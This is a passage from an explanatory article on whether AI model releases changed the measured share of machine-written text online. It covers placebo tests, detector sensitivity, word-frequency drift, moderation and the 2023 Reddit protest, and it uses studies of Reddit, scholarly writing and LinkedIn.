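If an informational subreddit goes from 1,000 to 1,100 posts a month while a hobby subreddit goes from 500 to 525, the effect is ln 1.10 − ln 1.05, or 0.047, a rise of about 5 percent relative to the hobby subreddit. Anything that changed posting across all of Reddit by the same proportion cancels out. Ibrahim and Zaki's regression applies this method, called difference-in-differences, to all the communities at once.

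Informational subreddits gained 5.1 percent more posts than expected based on the hobby subreddits. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.4 percent to a rise of about 14 percent. It includes zero, so the number of posts may not have changed, but it excludes the 8.3 percent decline that an earlier study reported for advice communities on Reddit.

Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the comparison at 66 placebo dates, treating each as a pretend launch. The earliest comparison uses data from January 2017, and the last ends before ChatGPT came out. The table gives their results, converted from logarithms to percentages.

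| Type of subreddit | Effect at ChatGPT's release | Average at 66 placebo dates | Range at placebo dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | +5.1% | −0.4% | −12.5% to +9.7% |
| Emotional support | −1.8% | +11.0% | −17.1% to +27.4% |
| Curiosity | −18.3% | −17.9% | −24.8% to −10.2% |

The curiosity subreddits were losing posts long before ChatGPT, so their decline after its release is weak evidence that people took their questions to it. They lost 18 percent of their posts relative to the hobby subreddits, with a p-value of 0.002, which means that chance differences between communities would rarely produce such a large fall. But they had already been losing about 18 percent a year for at least five years, and all 66 placebo estimates are negative. Better search engines may have caused the earlier decline. The test could still have missed a small extra loss after ChatGPT's release, because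 it could detect only changes of about 9 percent or more.

A low p-value is therefore not enough to date an effect. It accounts for random differences among communities, but it is valid only if the groups would otherwise have moved together. Ibrahim and Zaki tested this assumption for a direct comparison between informational and support subreddits. The difference was statistically significant at three of five placebo dates that overlap little, although a sound test should give a false alarm only about one time in twenty. They therefore decided not to interpret that comparison at ChatGPT's release.

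A researcher should not simply subtract the average placebo result from the change at the release. In the support subreddits, posts fell by 1.8 percent at the release, against an average gain of 11 percent at the placebo dates. The placebo results vary so much that the release is only one standard deviation below their average, so the gap is not strong evidence that ChatGPT reduced posts by more than a tenth. The 66 dates also contain much less information than 66 independent comparisons would, since comparisons one month apart share ten of their twelve months of data.

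Two later rises in posts to the informational subreddits could be mistaken for release effects. Relative to the hobby subreddits, posts rose by about 40 percent in June to August 2023, and again in early 2024. Claude 2 and Llama 2 came out in July 2023, and Claude 3 in March 2024. However, the first rise came during the subreddits' protest against Reddit's pricing, and Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024. Over 2024 and 2025 as a whole, posts in the informational subreddits were 24 percent higher than the controls predict. Ibrahim and Zaki do not attribute that rise to ChatGPT either, because it overlaps with Google's changes and they had only one placebo period of that length.

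Post counts also don't measure the share of machine-written text. If a subreddit's members write 1,000 posts a month before a release, then 900 on their own and 100 with a chatbot afterward, the share rises from 0 to 10 percent while the count stays the same. Ibrahim and Zaki used detectors to look for such a replacement, but their results are better evidence of the detectors' limits than of the date of any effect. Their placebo results are still a warning for studies of the share, because one type of community can drift away from another for years without AI.

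Placebo dates are harder to find for later releases than for ChatGPT, where a researcher can use years of earlier months. A fair placebo for GPT-4 or GPT-4o has to come after November 2022, when the share was already rising, and almost no month since then is free of releases. One substitute is to shift the whole release calendar by a random number of weeks, many times, and count how often the shifted calendar fits the peaks as well as the real one.

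### Releases that the public could not use

Some releases could hardly have affected what people wrote, so researchers can use them as controls. In *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?*, Brogly and McElroy tested ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot alongside two earlier models. GPT-3 came out in June 2020 and had far fewer users than ChatGPT. DeepMind announced Gopher in December 2021 but, as far as Brogly and McElroy know, never gave the public a way to use it.

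One study collected 451 million headlines and link texts from 26,212 news websites, dated September 2016 to June 2023. A program measured 175 features of each text, such as its pronouns, superlatives and names of people. The study averaged each feature by day and fitted an interrupted time series, once with the break at ChatGPT's release and once at Copilot's. It looked for a sustained change, meaning a significant trend after the release.

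| What happened to the feature | Number of features |
|---|---|
| No sustained change after ChatGPT or Copilot | 44 |
| Changed after ChatGPT or Copilot, but also after an earlier model | 91 |
| Changed after ChatGPT or Copilot and passed the controls | 13 |

The three groups add up to 148, and Brogly and McElroy do not account for the other 27 features. Without the controls, they would have had 104 changes to attribute to ChatGPT or Copilot. The controls removed 91 of these, or seven out of eight.

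Even 13 features may be too many, because the table of results appears to mark seven of them as having changed after either GPT-3 or Gopher, which would leave six that passed both controls. Testing 175 features at the usual 5 percent level would also produce about nine false positives on average if none had changed.

The statistical method probably caused many of the false alarms. Headlines on one day resemble those of the days around it, because an election or a war stays in the news for weeks. The 708 days of data therefore provide much less evidence than 708 independent days would. Ordinary regression does not account for this similarity, called autocorrelation, and makes random drift look significant. Brogly and McElroy did not correct for it because doing so for so many regressions would have taken too much time and memory.

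Control releases can show that a method finds effects everywhere, but a feature may pass this test by luck. They are most useful when a model is widely publicised but few people can use it, as with GPT-6 Astra, which was at first available only to selected organisations. If a forum's share had jumped in mid-September 2026, soon after Astra's release, the new model would be an unlikely cause. A researcher who often found such jumps would have reason to distrust the method.

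### Release dates as candidate break points

Dai and colleagues took another approach to r/ChatGPT. They sorted the subreddit's posts by topic and let a program choose which of the twelve OpenAI releases, if any, coincided with a bend in each topic's share of posts. Their model consists of straight lines joined at release dates:

λ(t) = β₀ + γ₁·max(0, t − τ₁) + … + γ₁₂·max(0, t − τ₁₂)

λ(t) is the fitted percentage of posts on a topic on day t, β₀ is the starting level and τ₁ to τ₁₂ are the release dates. The term max(0, t − τ) is zero until a release and then counts the days since, so each γ is the change in slope at that release. If a topic is steady at 1 percent until GPT-4o comes out and its γ there is 0.004, the topic reaches 1.4 percent a hundred days later.

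The program fits a line to each topic with no bends, then with the best single bend, the best two, and so on. It stops when another bend improves the fit by less than 1 percent, and it drops any bend that barely changes the line. Dai and colleagues repeat the procedure on 100 bootstrap samples, each drawn at random from the original posts so that some posts appear more than once and others not at all. They report a bend only if it appears in the fits for at least 50 of the 100 samples.

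| Topic of post | January 2023 | Later level | Date of upward bend | Samples with that bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support or therapy | 0.7% | 3.0% (November 2025) | 13 May 2024, GPT-4o | 79 |
| Attachment to a chatbot or companionship | 0.6% | 3.8% (April 2025) | 13 May 2024, GPT-4o | 63 |
| Personal stories of positive impact | 2.8% | 3.1% (January 2025) | 13 May 2024, GPT-4o | 74 |
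| AI consciousness | 1.5% | 2.8% (April 2025) | 30 July 2024, Advanced Voice Mode | 53 |
| Poetic language | 1.0% | 6.8% (April 2025) | 30 July 2024, Advanced Voice Mode | 87 |

Posts on emotional use became more common after GPT-4o, and the content of other posts changed in the same direction. Among posts about ChatGPT's positive impact, the share about mental health rose from 14 percent before GPT-4o to 41 percent afterwards, while the share about productivity stayed at 23 percent.

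The bootstrap rule guards against bends that depend on a few unusual posts, but not against bends caused by something other than a release. The program could choose only from the listed dates, so it would probably have assigned any bend between about 12 March and 21 June 2024 to GPT-4o, the nearest release. In that period OpenAI also dropped the sign-up requirement and launched a memory feature, which lets the chatbot recall details from earlier conversations. Memory could well make people feel more attached to a chatbot. Dai and colleagues mention the feature and say they are not making formal causal claims. They also averaged each series over 30 days, which makes the date of any bend less precise.

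One doubtful match is the topic of posts with poetic language. These posts appear to be long passages written by a chatbot, so this is the only topic in the table that tracks machine-written text itself. Their trend bends upward at the release of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. A voice feature seems unlikely to make people paste more chatbot prose into a forum. An update to the underlying model or a fashion among members would explain the change better.

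The program found more than 40 bends that met the rule, across 86 topics. Any series that curves slowly needs a bend somewhere, even if no release affected it. Dai and colleagues do not report how many bends the program would have found with twelve dates picked at random, so readers can't tell how unusual 40 is.

OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 gives mixed support to the idea that GPT-4o was special. In the following week, people wrote 1,332 posts complaining about the change or about lost conversations, and at least 406 of these involved emotional use, so some people were attached to that model in particular. But posts about attachment had already peaked in April, and posts about emotional support were still at 3.0 percent in November. If GPT-4o alone had driven the support posts, one might expect them to decline once it was no longer the default.

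### Scholarly writing, release by release

Regressions can also estimate a separate effect for each release. In *Who Gets Seen in the Age of AI?*, Khan, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this for computer science articles published between January 2021 and January 2025. They collected 238,218 records, with abstracts where available, and used 97,995 in the regressions. They scored the texts with Binoculars, which gives lower scores to more machine-like text.

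Their model gives each article a period according to the latest release before its publication:

B = δ₀ + δ₁·D₁ + δ₂·D₂ + δ₃·D₃ + δ₄·D₄ + controls

B is the article's Binoculars score. D₁ is 1 if the article came out in the GPT-3.5 period and 0 otherwise, and the other three D terms are defined the same way for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released in July 2024. Each δ is the difference in score from articles published before ChatGPT, after adjusting for the author's citation record and the journal's rank. Khan and colleagues ran a similar regression on whether Binoculars classified the text as machine-written.

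| Period | Change in average score (Western authors) | Change in odds of a machine-written label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +0.0001 (not significant) | +9% (not significant) |
| GPT-4 | +0.0022 (borderline) | +19% |
| GPT-4o | −0.0019 | +44% |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.0050 | +83% |

The score column covers Western authors because the regression has extra terms for authors in the Global East. Even the largest change in score is less than a tenth of the standard deviation between articles, which is 0.059. In the GPT-4 period, the average text became slightly more human-like while the odds of a machine-written label rose, so the two measures show opposite trends.

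Khan and colleagues conclude that only GPT-4o mini clearly differs from the others, because the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and GPT-4o overlap. This is cautious, because two estimates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the gap between the labels in the GPT-4 and GPT-4o periods is about 2.5 standard errors.

But differences between period averages are weak evidence of release effects. If the share of machine-written abstracts rose by one percentage point every month from December 2022, and no later release had any effect, the average share would still be about 2 percent in the GPT-3.5 period, 10 in the GPT-4 period, 18 in the GPT-4o period and 23 in the GPT-4o mini period. The regression would estimate four successively larger effects, much like the pattern in the right-hand column. To separate a release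 effect from a steady climb, the regression would need a trend within each period and a test for a jump or bend at each release date.

Publication delays make the labels even less reliable, since many articles that came out in the autumn of 2024 must have been in draft before GPT-4o mini existed. Some authors may have polished their final versions with it, but earlier chatbots probably account for much of the higher scores in that period.

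### Talk about models and text written by models

Discussion of AI changes much more sharply in response to releases than any measure of machine-written text does. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) studied 668,063 posts from October 2022 to December 2025 in 20 subreddits about AI systems. They used language models to identify which AI model each post mentioned and whether the post was positive, neutral or negative, then compared periods of equal length before and after each release.

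| Release | Change in the discussion |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Posts about unmet expectations rose by 19.4 percentage points |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Posts mentioning a single model rose from 119 to 2,253 |
| Grok 3 | Posts mentioning a single model rose from 331 to 1,839 |
| Claude 4 | Negative posts fell by 10.5 percentage points, positive ones rose by 5.3 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points, positive ones fell by 3.5 |

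Rahimzadeh and colleagues had no control communities or placebo dates, but coincidence is a poor explanation for the 19-fold increase they found in posts about a newly released model. Dai and colleagues counted 4,898 posts on r/ChatGPT in the week after GPT-5's release, or about 700 a day, compared with an average of 125 a day over the three years. Some of those posts could not have been written earlier because they complained that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o.

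Discussion can increase without use increasing. Many of the posts about DeepSeek R1 came from people who got errors or could not access it, and after GPT-4o's launch many people asked why they did not yet have the voice and video features shown in the demonstration. A topic's share of the discussion can also shrink while ChatGPT gains users, as happened with programming on r/ChatGPT.

None of this measures the share of machine-written text. A member who pastes a chatbot's answer into r/personalfinance usually has no reason to mention the model, and a member who writes an angry post about GPT-5 may not have used a chatbot at all. Rahimzadeh and colleagues say that some posts in their sample may be machine-written but that they cannot reliably identify which. Some posts do both, as when people share a new model's output to show what it can do. Such posts could cause a short surge of machine-written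 text in AI subreddits after a release, with no change in how people write elsewhere.

### Which releases have passed a test

The evidence for a release effect is strongest for ChatGPT's own release. The jumps on Medium and Quora came in the month after the release, and no other widely available chatbot came out that month. Researchers also did not pick the release date by looking at the data.

Journal peer reviews can serve as a comparison group for conference reviews. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) uses word frequencies to estimate the AI-written share of reviews at three machine-learning conferences and at the Nature Portfolio journals. After ChatGPT came out, the share rose sharply at all three conferences, but at the journals it stayed within the method's margin of error on text with no AI in it. If reviewers everywhere had begun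 to prefer the adjectives that chatbots use, the estimate should have risen at the journals too. The journals are not a perfect control, since their reviewers could also use ChatGPT, but their flat estimates make a general drift in language or a fault in the method less likely. A fourth conference, EMNLP, had the highest estimate, about 16.9 percent, but there were no reviews from before the release to compare it with, so it can't be used to tell when the rise began.

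No later release has passed a comparable test for its effect on the share. The dates of the Reddit peaks fit GPT-4's release poorly, and estimates of its effect in scholarly writing disagree on direction. A steady climb would also produce GPT-4o mini's larger estimate. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 clearly changed what people discussed, but that is a different outcome from the share.

GPT-4o is the strongest candidate for a release effect among the later releases, because the trends for several related topics on r/ChatGPT bent upward at its date and many free users got the model at once. However, those topics cover only what people there said they used ChatGPT for, and the memory feature came out two weeks earlier. Repeating the analysis with random dates would show how often that many related topics bend together by chance, but it could not separate the effect of GPT-4o from that of the memory feature.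 That would require a group of users who got one and not the other.

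## What besides people's use of AI can make the measured share rise or fall?

The measured share may bend exactly on a release date for reasons unrelated to how much people use chatbots. A new model may write in a way that the detector misses, words typical of chatbots may go out of fashion, moderators may delete more posts, or people may write less themselves. Placebo dates do not reveal the detector problem, because the detector would start to fail at the real release and not at the placebo dates.

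### New models and old detectors

Ibrahim and Zaki also calculated how well their two detectors separated the four models' texts from human ones, using a measure called AUROC. It is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen machine-written text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

| Model | Posts, Fast-DetectGPT | Posts, Binoculars | Comments, Fast-DetectGPT | Comments, Binoculars |
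|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.966 | 0.967 | 0.794 | 0.939 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.916 | 0.963 | 0.664 | 0.850 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.889 | 0.935 | 0.585 | 0.768 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.875 | 0.896 | 0.552 | 0.698 |

Both detectors did worst on GLM-5.2, the only one of the four models released in 2026. But DeepSeek-V3 came out before Claude Sonnet 4 and was harder to detect, so age does not fully explain the results. Each model also comes from a different company, so the test cannot separate the effect of a model's age from that of its maker's style.

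A study that counts flagged posts depends on the detector's sensitivity at a strict threshold, which can be low even when the AUROC is 0.875. Ibrahim and Zaki publish the average and spread of the scores, which allow a rough estimate of that sensitivity if the scores follow bell curves. A Fast-DetectGPT threshold that wrongly flags 1 percent of human posts would catch about 55 percent of GPT-4o's posts and 19 percent of GLM-5.2's. For comments, the figures are about 8 percent and 1 percent, so the detector would flag GLM-5.2's comments about as often as human ones.

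If a detector becomes less sensitive, the measured share falls even when use does not. Suppose 10 percent of a forum's posts are machine-written in each of two years, and the detector's false-positive rate is 1 percent. In the first year its sensitivity is 90 percent, so it flags 9 percent of posts correctly and 0.9 percent wrongly, and the measured share is 9.9 percent. In the second year members have moved to a newer model and sensitivity is 60 percent, so the measured share is 6 + 0.9, or 6.9 percent. The correction formula would recover the 10 percent in both years, but only if the researcher knew each year's sensitivity.

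Ibrahim and Zaki found that real Reddit posts and comments from 2024–25 scored almost the same as those from 2021–22. Either Reddit had little machine-written text or the detector missed it. For posts, the first explanation is better. If models had written 10 percent of posts, the average score would have risen by about 0.25 for text like GPT-4o's or 0.16 for text like GLM-5.2's. Instead, the average fell by 0.03 to 0.16 in all four types of community. Something other than AI, such as a change in topics or members, must have lowered it, and that could have hidden a few percent of machine-written posts.

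The finding is much weaker for comments, because the average would have risen by only 0.02 if a tenth of all comments had resembled GLM-5.2's. Fast-DetectGPT also misses most AI-edited text, so neither result rules out widespread editing with a chatbot.

The general fall in scores can also make AI use appear to rise. Posts in both informational and hobby subreddits scored as less machine-like than before, but the scores of hobby posts fell 0.053 points further. Ibrahim and Zaki convert this difference into an extra 2 to 3 percentage points of machine-written posts in informational subreddits.

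### Sudden failures at a release

A detector's sensitivity can drop abruptly from one model version to the next. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on each company's earlier versions, set the threshold so that 1 percent of human abstracts would be wrongly flagged, and tested the detectors on the next version. For 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors, the detectors caught more than 85 percent of the rewrites. They caught only 26.6 percent of GPT-5's rewrites and 3.8 percent of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. These two versions also differed most in vocabulary from their closest predecessors.

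Such a failure could easily be mistaken for a release effect. Suppose a tenth of a forum's posts are machine-written, and every chatbot user switches from a model whose text the detector catches 95 percent of the time to one whose text it catches 26.6 percent of the time. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the measured share drops from 10.4 to 3.6 percent. OpenAI moved many ChatGPT users from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025, so a sharp fall in a forum's measured share that month could come from the detector alone.

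Nakajima and Mizuno ran version 3.3.2 of Pangram, a commercial detector, on 400 rewrites by each model and found no significant trend in its misses by model release date. It missed 6.5 percent of GPT-5's rewrites, the lowest figure of all, but 79.8 percent of Muse-Glimmer's. When users moved to GPT-5, the share measured with Pangram could therefore have risen while the share measured with an older classifier fell. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 at the end of September 2026, so anyone using it to track a forum had to change detectors partway through, which can itself shift the measured share.

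These tests used abstracts from a scientific journal, and forum posts may give different rates. Some evidence also suggests that newer models are not inherently harder to detect. *LLMTrace* (2025) compares detection accuracy with the release dates of 29 models and finds that one of its detectors did better on newer ones. It attributes this to the training data, which contained few texts from the old, small models and many from recent commercial ones. The match between a model and the detector's training data therefore probably matters more than the model's age.

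Visokay and colleagues build this uncertainty into their estimates for web pages. Their statistical model lets the detectors' sensitivity and false-positive rate drift after the calibration period. Because the assumed drift averages zero, it mainly widens the margin of error. They also have to assume that sensitivity drifts together for all groups of pages in the same language stratum, since a detector that gets worse on one group produces the same data as that group using less AI.

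### Words that come and go

Studies that count words that chatbots overuse have a similar problem. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched 1.25 million journal articles from the publisher MDPI for 80 words and phrases that people associate with AI. Most became much more common between 2021 and 2024, but 30 became rarer in 2025. The table gives the percentage of articles that contained each word.

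| Word | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| meticulous | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| intricate | 1.7% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| underscores | 0.8% | 0.7% | 3.8% | 15.6% | 22.8% |
| enhance | 28.1% | 29.2% | 37.1% | 52.1% | 65.3% |

The measured share depends on which words are tracked. An estimate based only on "delve" would show AI use more than halving in 2025, while one based only on "underscores" would show it growing by almost half. Some of the 30 words, such as "moreover" and "furthermore", were poor markers because they had been declining since before ChatGPT. Newer models may use the other words less, or authors may delete them because readers now recognise them as signs of AI. Journal articles also take months to publish, so forum posts may show the same changes earlier.

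Methods that combine many words are less affected by a change in the use of any one word, but they still depend on which model supplied the machine examples. In the earlier word-counting example, an adjective occurs in 1 percent of human sentences and 11 percent of machine sentences, so it occurs in 2 percent of sentences on a forum where 10 percent are machine-written. If those machine-written sentences come instead from a new model that uses the adjective in 6 percent of its sentences, it occurs in only 1.5 percent of the forum's sentences. A researcher who still assumes 11 percent would estimate a machine-written share of 5 percent, half the true share.

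People can cause the opposite error by picking up chatbots' phrasing. If they start using the same adjective in 1.5 percent of their own sentences while the chatbot keeps using it in 11 percent, the forum's figure rises to 2.45 percent and the estimate to 14.5 percent. This is plausible because Yakura and colleagues found that such words spread faster in podcasts after ChatGPT's release.

Human writing was already changing before chatbots. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tests detection methods on scientific abstracts that people wrote between 2010 and 2020. One method, trained on labelled examples, classified 2.3 percent of sentences from 2010 as AI-generated and 15.1 percent of those from 2020. Abstracts are more formal than online posts, but the error grew by more than a percentage point a year on average. A baseline from 2022 may therefore be too low for human posts from 2025. This is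 hard to check because few recent posts are certain to be human.

### Rules and removals

Subreddits increasingly have rules about AI. In *AI Rules?* (2025), Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues collected the rules of the same 227,737 English-language subreddits in July 2023 and November 2024, and used GPT-4o mini to identify which rules were about AI.

| Subreddits | With AI rules, July 2023 | With AI rules, November 2024 |
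|---|---|---|
| All 227,737 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Largest 1 percent by subscribers | 8.4% | 17.1% |

Large subreddits matter most here because La Cava and colleagues chose their 51 subreddits from the 1,000 largest. At the 2024 rate, about nine of the 51 would have had an AI rule. In the full set of AI rules from November 2024, 55 percent were outright bans, 24 percent were bans with exceptions, and 18 percent required people to disclose AI use. Nearly half concerned images, so rules about text were less common than AI rules overall.

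A rule against AI-written posts can lower the measured share because members stop using chatbots, which is a real change in use, or because moderators remove the posts. Suppose members submit 1,000 posts, 100 of them machine-written, and moderators remove 60 of the machine-written posts and 10 human posts by mistake. That leaves 930 posts, of which 40, or 4.3 percent, are machine-written. If moderators started removing posts in March, the measured share would fall from 10 to 4.3 percent that month without any change in what members submit. Lloyd and colleagues checked the rules only twice, so their data don't show when a particular subreddit changed its rules precisely enough to compare the timing with changes in the share.

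Whether removed posts count toward the measured share depends on the archive and the researcher. Ibrahim and Zaki left out deleted and removed posts. *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community* (2018), which used the monthly Reddit data dumps, reports that the author appears as "[deleted]" when people delete their accounts or moderators remove comments. A researcher who counts chatbot users by name has to exclude these comments, or they will look like the work of one very active member. If moderators ban the heaviest chatbot users, the excluded comments will include many of theirs.

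Moderators do not have a reliable way to find machine-written posts either. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We’re Missing*, interviewed 15 Reddit moderators in the summer of 2023, who relied mostly on rules of thumb. One from the cryptocurrency subreddit said AI posts had been a top concern in early 2023 but that things had since calmed down. That fits a first surge that faded, but it is one person's impression, and moderators would also notice fewer AI posts if they got worse at spotting them.

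The measured share can also rise because people grow more suspicious. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied r/RealOrAI, where members guess whether images and videos are real. Over about a year, the odds that they would mistake a real item for AI rose by about 16 percent a month. If moderators of text forums grew more suspicious in the same way, they would remove more human posts, and counts of accusations would rise even if AI use stayed the same. Judging images is a different task from judging text, so this finding is a reason to distrust such counts but doesn't show that they are inflated.

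### The protest of June 2023

The measured share is a fraction, so it can rise when the number of human posts falls. If a subreddit has 980 human comments and 20 machine-written ones in a month, the share is 2 percent. If human comments drop to 280 the next month and machine-written ones stay at 20, the share is 6.7 percent.

Reddit had a disruption of this kind in the summer of 2023, after the company decided to charge some outside apps for its API, the interface they use to read and write posts. Morris (2023), in *Your favorite subreddit is probably dark*, counted nearly 7,200 subreddits that moderators had closed in protest by the morning of 12 June. The closures continued on and off through the month, according to *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), which describes an experiment that was running on Reddit at the time.

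The protest strongly affected r/malefashionadvice, which had the highest share of any social support subreddit, 7.69 percent of long comments in July 2023. The subreddit was still private that month, and its moderators were sending members to Discord and Substack, according to Slashdot's *One of Reddit's Biggest Communities Is Suggesting Users Move To Discord*. Reddit removed the moderators on 20 July. By the next day, it had reopened the subreddit in a restricted mode where only selected users could start posts, according to iPhone in Canada's *Reddit Seizes Control of Last Major Subreddit Rebellion* (2023).

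Most of the comments behind the July peak therefore probably date from the last eleven or twelve days of the month. Gizmodo reported that the account that had taken over asked people to volunteer as moderators by commenting, so some of those comments may not have been about fashion. La Cava and colleagues publish monthly comment numbers for each type of community but not for each subreddit. After three weeks of closure, the number of long comments may have been close to 13, the fewest that could produce the peak. The peak is very weak evidence about how AI use changed in July 2023.

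It is unclear whether r/askscience, which peaked at 6.33 percent in the same month, took part in the protest. Its number of comments is also unpublished, but it must be at least 79, the smallest total that gives 6.33 percent (5 flagged comments out of 79). With 79 comments, the margin of error would run from about 3 to 14 percent. With several hundred, the peak would be much harder to dismiss as chance.

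The protest cannot explain every peak from that year. Moderators closed r/funny on 12 June, but its share of flagged comments peaked in May. The share in r/teenagers peaked in February.

The protest could also have affected the share in subreddits that stayed open. Engadget's *Reddit takes control of popular subreddit that protested API changes* reported that Reddit's traffic dropped sizably and that many of the outside apps had helped with moderation. When developers abandoned those apps, moderators may have removed fewer machine-written comments. Reddit's average could also shift if the closed subreddits had a different share from the open ones. For example, if two equally active subreddits have shares of 1 percent and 5 percent, their average is 3 percent, and it rises to 5 percent if the first one closes.

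### Who posts, and in which season

The measured share can also change because different people post. In Chambers and Kelley's comparison, the flag rates for autism-related and general subreddits differed by only 0.4 percentage points, so replacing one group of writers entirely with the other would raise the measured share by at most that much. A change of that size could matter for Reddit as a whole, where the measured share rose by only about one point, but not for Medium, where it rose to 37 percent. The error could be larger with detectors whose flag rates differ more between groups of writers.

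Seasons could matter if, for example, students use chatbots more during the school year. Ibrahim and Zaki measured seasonal swings in the number of posts, but not in the share. From 2018 to 2021, posts in emotional support subreddits were about 5 percent below their yearly average from December to May, and posts in informational and hobby subreddits were less than 1 percent below. If human posts fell by 5 percent and the number of machine-written posts stayed the same, a machine-written share of 10 percent would rise only to about 10.5 percent. Swings in the number of posts are probably too small to cause the Reddit peaks, although a six-month average can hide larger changes in single months.

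No one has measured whether chatbot use itself follows the school year on Reddit, Medium and Quora. The February peak in r/teenagers came during term and the July peak in r/askscience came when many schools were on holiday, but two peaks are not enough to establish a seasonal pattern. La Cava and colleagues' data cover only two full years after ChatGPT's release, and the first includes the initial surge, so comparing July 2023 with July 2024 would mix any seasonal effect with the end of that surge.

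## Did the share hold, fall or grow in 2025 and 2026?

The monthly series for Medium, Quora and Reddit end in 2024. For 2025 and 2026, the evidence on communities comes mainly from a study of LinkedIn authors and from companies that sell detectors, and it covers only months. The measured AI-written share on LinkedIn grew in the spring of 2026 and then levelled off, while people still wrote nearly all the replies on Reddit. On the wider web, about half of new articles have been AI-generated since early 2025, but the AI-written share of all pages online is still growing.

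### LinkedIn authors who used more or less AI

Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, scored 995,629 public LinkedIn posts by 420,288 authors, published between June 2025 and February 2026. They used EditLens, which calculates a score from 0 to 1 based on four ordered classes, from human-written to AI-generated. They kept only posts of at least 50 words. For a baseline, they also scored 109,355 posts from before ChatGPT's release.

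| | Posts from 2012 to March 2022 | Posts from June 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average AI score | 0.390 | 0.504 |
| In the lowest class (human-written) | 41.9% | 15.3% |
| In the two middle classes | 51.5% | 61.5% |
| In the highest class (AI-generated) | 6.6% | 23.2% |

Corrected for the old posts' 6.6 percent false-positive rate, the share of AI-generated posts is about 18 percent if EditLens catches all of them and 26 percent if it catches 70 percent. A score in the middle classes is poor evidence that a post is AI-edited, because half of the old posts fell into those classes and chatbots cannot have edited those posts. The baseline is also imperfect because the old posts come from a different data provider and cover a decade in which LinkedIn writing may have changed.

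Wu and colleagues do not publish monthly shares, but they did follow 44,936 people with at least four posts, splitting each person's posting period at its midpoint and comparing the two halves. The table shows what happened to authors whose average score rose by at least 0.1, barely changed or fell by at least 0.1. Engagement is the number of reactions and comments a post received.

| Change in AI score | Authors | Engagement per post | Comments per post | Words per post | Number of posts |
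|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 6,616 | +5.6% | +7.9% | +6.8% | +10.7% |
| Changed by less than 0.02 | 9,460 | +1.9% | +1.2% (not significant) | +1.3% | −5.7% |
| Fell | 6,314 | −6.4% | −10.7% | −4.1% | +4.5% |

Nearly as many authors cut back on AI as increased it, so there is little sign of growth among people who were already posting regularly. Many of these changes may not reflect a change of habit, though. The typical author had seven posts, so each half contains only three or four. If an author's habits stayed the same but scores varied from post to post as widely as they do across the whole sample, the difference between the two averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.10 by chance. The actual standard deviation is 0.105. One person's posts probably vary less than everyone's together, so chance need not explain all of it, but the two groups almost swapped scores, with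 one going from 0.412 to 0.579 and the other from 0.580 to 0.414.

When Wu and colleagues compared each post with others by the same person, an AI score 0.1 higher went with 1.5 percent more engagement. Ten features of the posts accounted for 92 percent of that association, mainly length and the absence of links to other sites. Posts with high AI scores tended to be long and have no links, and both features went with more reactions. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that people who care more about a post may both polish it with a chatbot and promote it harder.

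Authors who see their AI-assisted posts do better have a reason to continue, but on Medium, articles flagged as AI-written got about half as many claps as human ones. LinkedIn's heaviest AI users posted more often, averaging 5.3 posts in the sample against 3.9 for the lightest users. If a fifth of authors had a chatbot write all their posts and posted at the higher rate, while the rest wrote their own and posted at the lower rate, about 25 percent of posts would be AI-written rather than 20. A community's share can therefore rise without any new AI users if existing ones publish more.

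The sample probably overrepresents popular posts. The data provider collected posts that people had published, commented on or reacted to, and the median post had 66 reactions. If AI-assisted posts attract more reactions, they are more likely to end up in the sample.

### What users of browser extensions saw

Pangram and GPTZero offer browser extensions that label posts as users scroll. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) covers 1,002,627 posts from users of Pangram's extension who had agreed to share their results. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) covers 43 million posts that users of GPTZero's extension scanned between 23 February and 31 October. The table gives the percentage of posts flagged as AI-generated. The Pangram figures by length come from The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*.

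| Site | Pangram, 50–250 words, April–June 2026 | Pangram, over 250 words, April–June 2026 | GPTZero, July–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% | 42% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% | – |
| Facebook | – | – | 25% |
| X | 9% | 29% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% | – |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% | about 5% |
| YouTube | – | – | about 5% |

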